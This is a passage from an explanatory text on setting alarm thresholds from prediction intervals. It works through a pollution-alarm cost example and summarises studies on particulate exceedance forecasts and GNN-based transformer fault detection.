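Monitoring systems often use prediction intervals to trigger alarms, for example when the upper end of the interval passes a limit. For a central interval at level $1-\alpha$, this happens when the forecast probability of exceeding the limit is greater than $\alpha/2$. A 95% interval therefore triggers an alarm when this probability is above 2.5%, and an 80% interval does so when it is above 10%.

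Suppose a city's forecasts are calibrated. Over 1,000 days, the forecast risk of exceeding a pollution limit is 1% on 700 days, 5% on 200, 20% on 60 and 60% on 40. Pollution would exceed the limit on 53 days on average. The table assigns a loss of 9 to a missed event and 1 to a false alarm.

| Interval used for the alarm | Alarms | Events caught | Events missed | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
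| 95% | 300 | 46 | 7 | 254 | 317 |
| 80% | 100 | 36 | 17 | 64 | 217 |
| 50% | 40 | 24 | 29 | 16 | 277 |

Wider intervals catch more events but also raise more false alarms. The 80% interval costs least here because its upper end is the 90% quantile, which the hospital also needed for its beds at these costs.

Intervals that are too narrow delay the alarm. If the true standard deviation is 5 µg/m³ but the model estimates 3, an alarm based on an 80% interval sounds when the risk reaches 22% instead of 10%. The city would miss more events than it planned for, even though it chose the correct interval level.

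Murad and colleagues also trained versions of their networks to directly forecast the probability of exceeding a limit. At one Trondheim station, for every 100 hours with too many fine particles, the Bayesian network detected 42 and raised about 6 false alarms. The GNN detected 45 and raised about 24. Which is better depends on whether detecting 3 more hours is worth 18 more false alarms. At another station, no method detected any of the hours with too many fine particles.

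The researchers suggest a second threshold, so that the city acts only if the probability and the model's confidence in it are both high. This gave better decision scores over a wider range of settings than a single threshold did. It would reduce false alarms, but it could also suppress an alarm in unfamiliar conditions, when the model is least able to rule out danger. Where missing an event could do serious harm, low confidence is a reason to send someone to check.

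Alarms don't require a separate interval for each measurement. In *Residual-aware health prediction of power transformers via spatiotemporal graph neural networks*, Zeng and Chu (2025) monitor transformers, which change the voltage in a power grid, so that engineers can repair faults before a blackout. The nodes are 18 variables of one transformer, such as oil temperature and load current. The GNN forecasts all of them a minute ahead, and Zeng and Chu combine the errors into one number, the root-mean-square error. They set the alarm threshold at the 95th percentile of this error on held-out data, which is nearly the same as using a conformal region for all 18 variables together.

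If conditions stay like those in the held-out data, 5% of minutes, or 72 a day, will exceed the threshold without any fault. Zeng and Chu therefore raise an alarm only after several consecutive minutes above it, which removes brief false alarms but delays real ones. They tried thresholds from the 90th percentile (144 such minutes a day) to the 99th (14 a day) and found the 95th the best compromise.

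That result comes from simulated faults. The paper also measures detection with the F1 score,

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

where $TP$ is the number of faults detected, $FP$ the number of false alarms and $FN$ the number of faults missed. The formula gives a false alarm and a missed fault the same weight. For a grid operator, an unnecessary inspection probably costs far less than a burnt-out transformer, so a lower threshold might be better.
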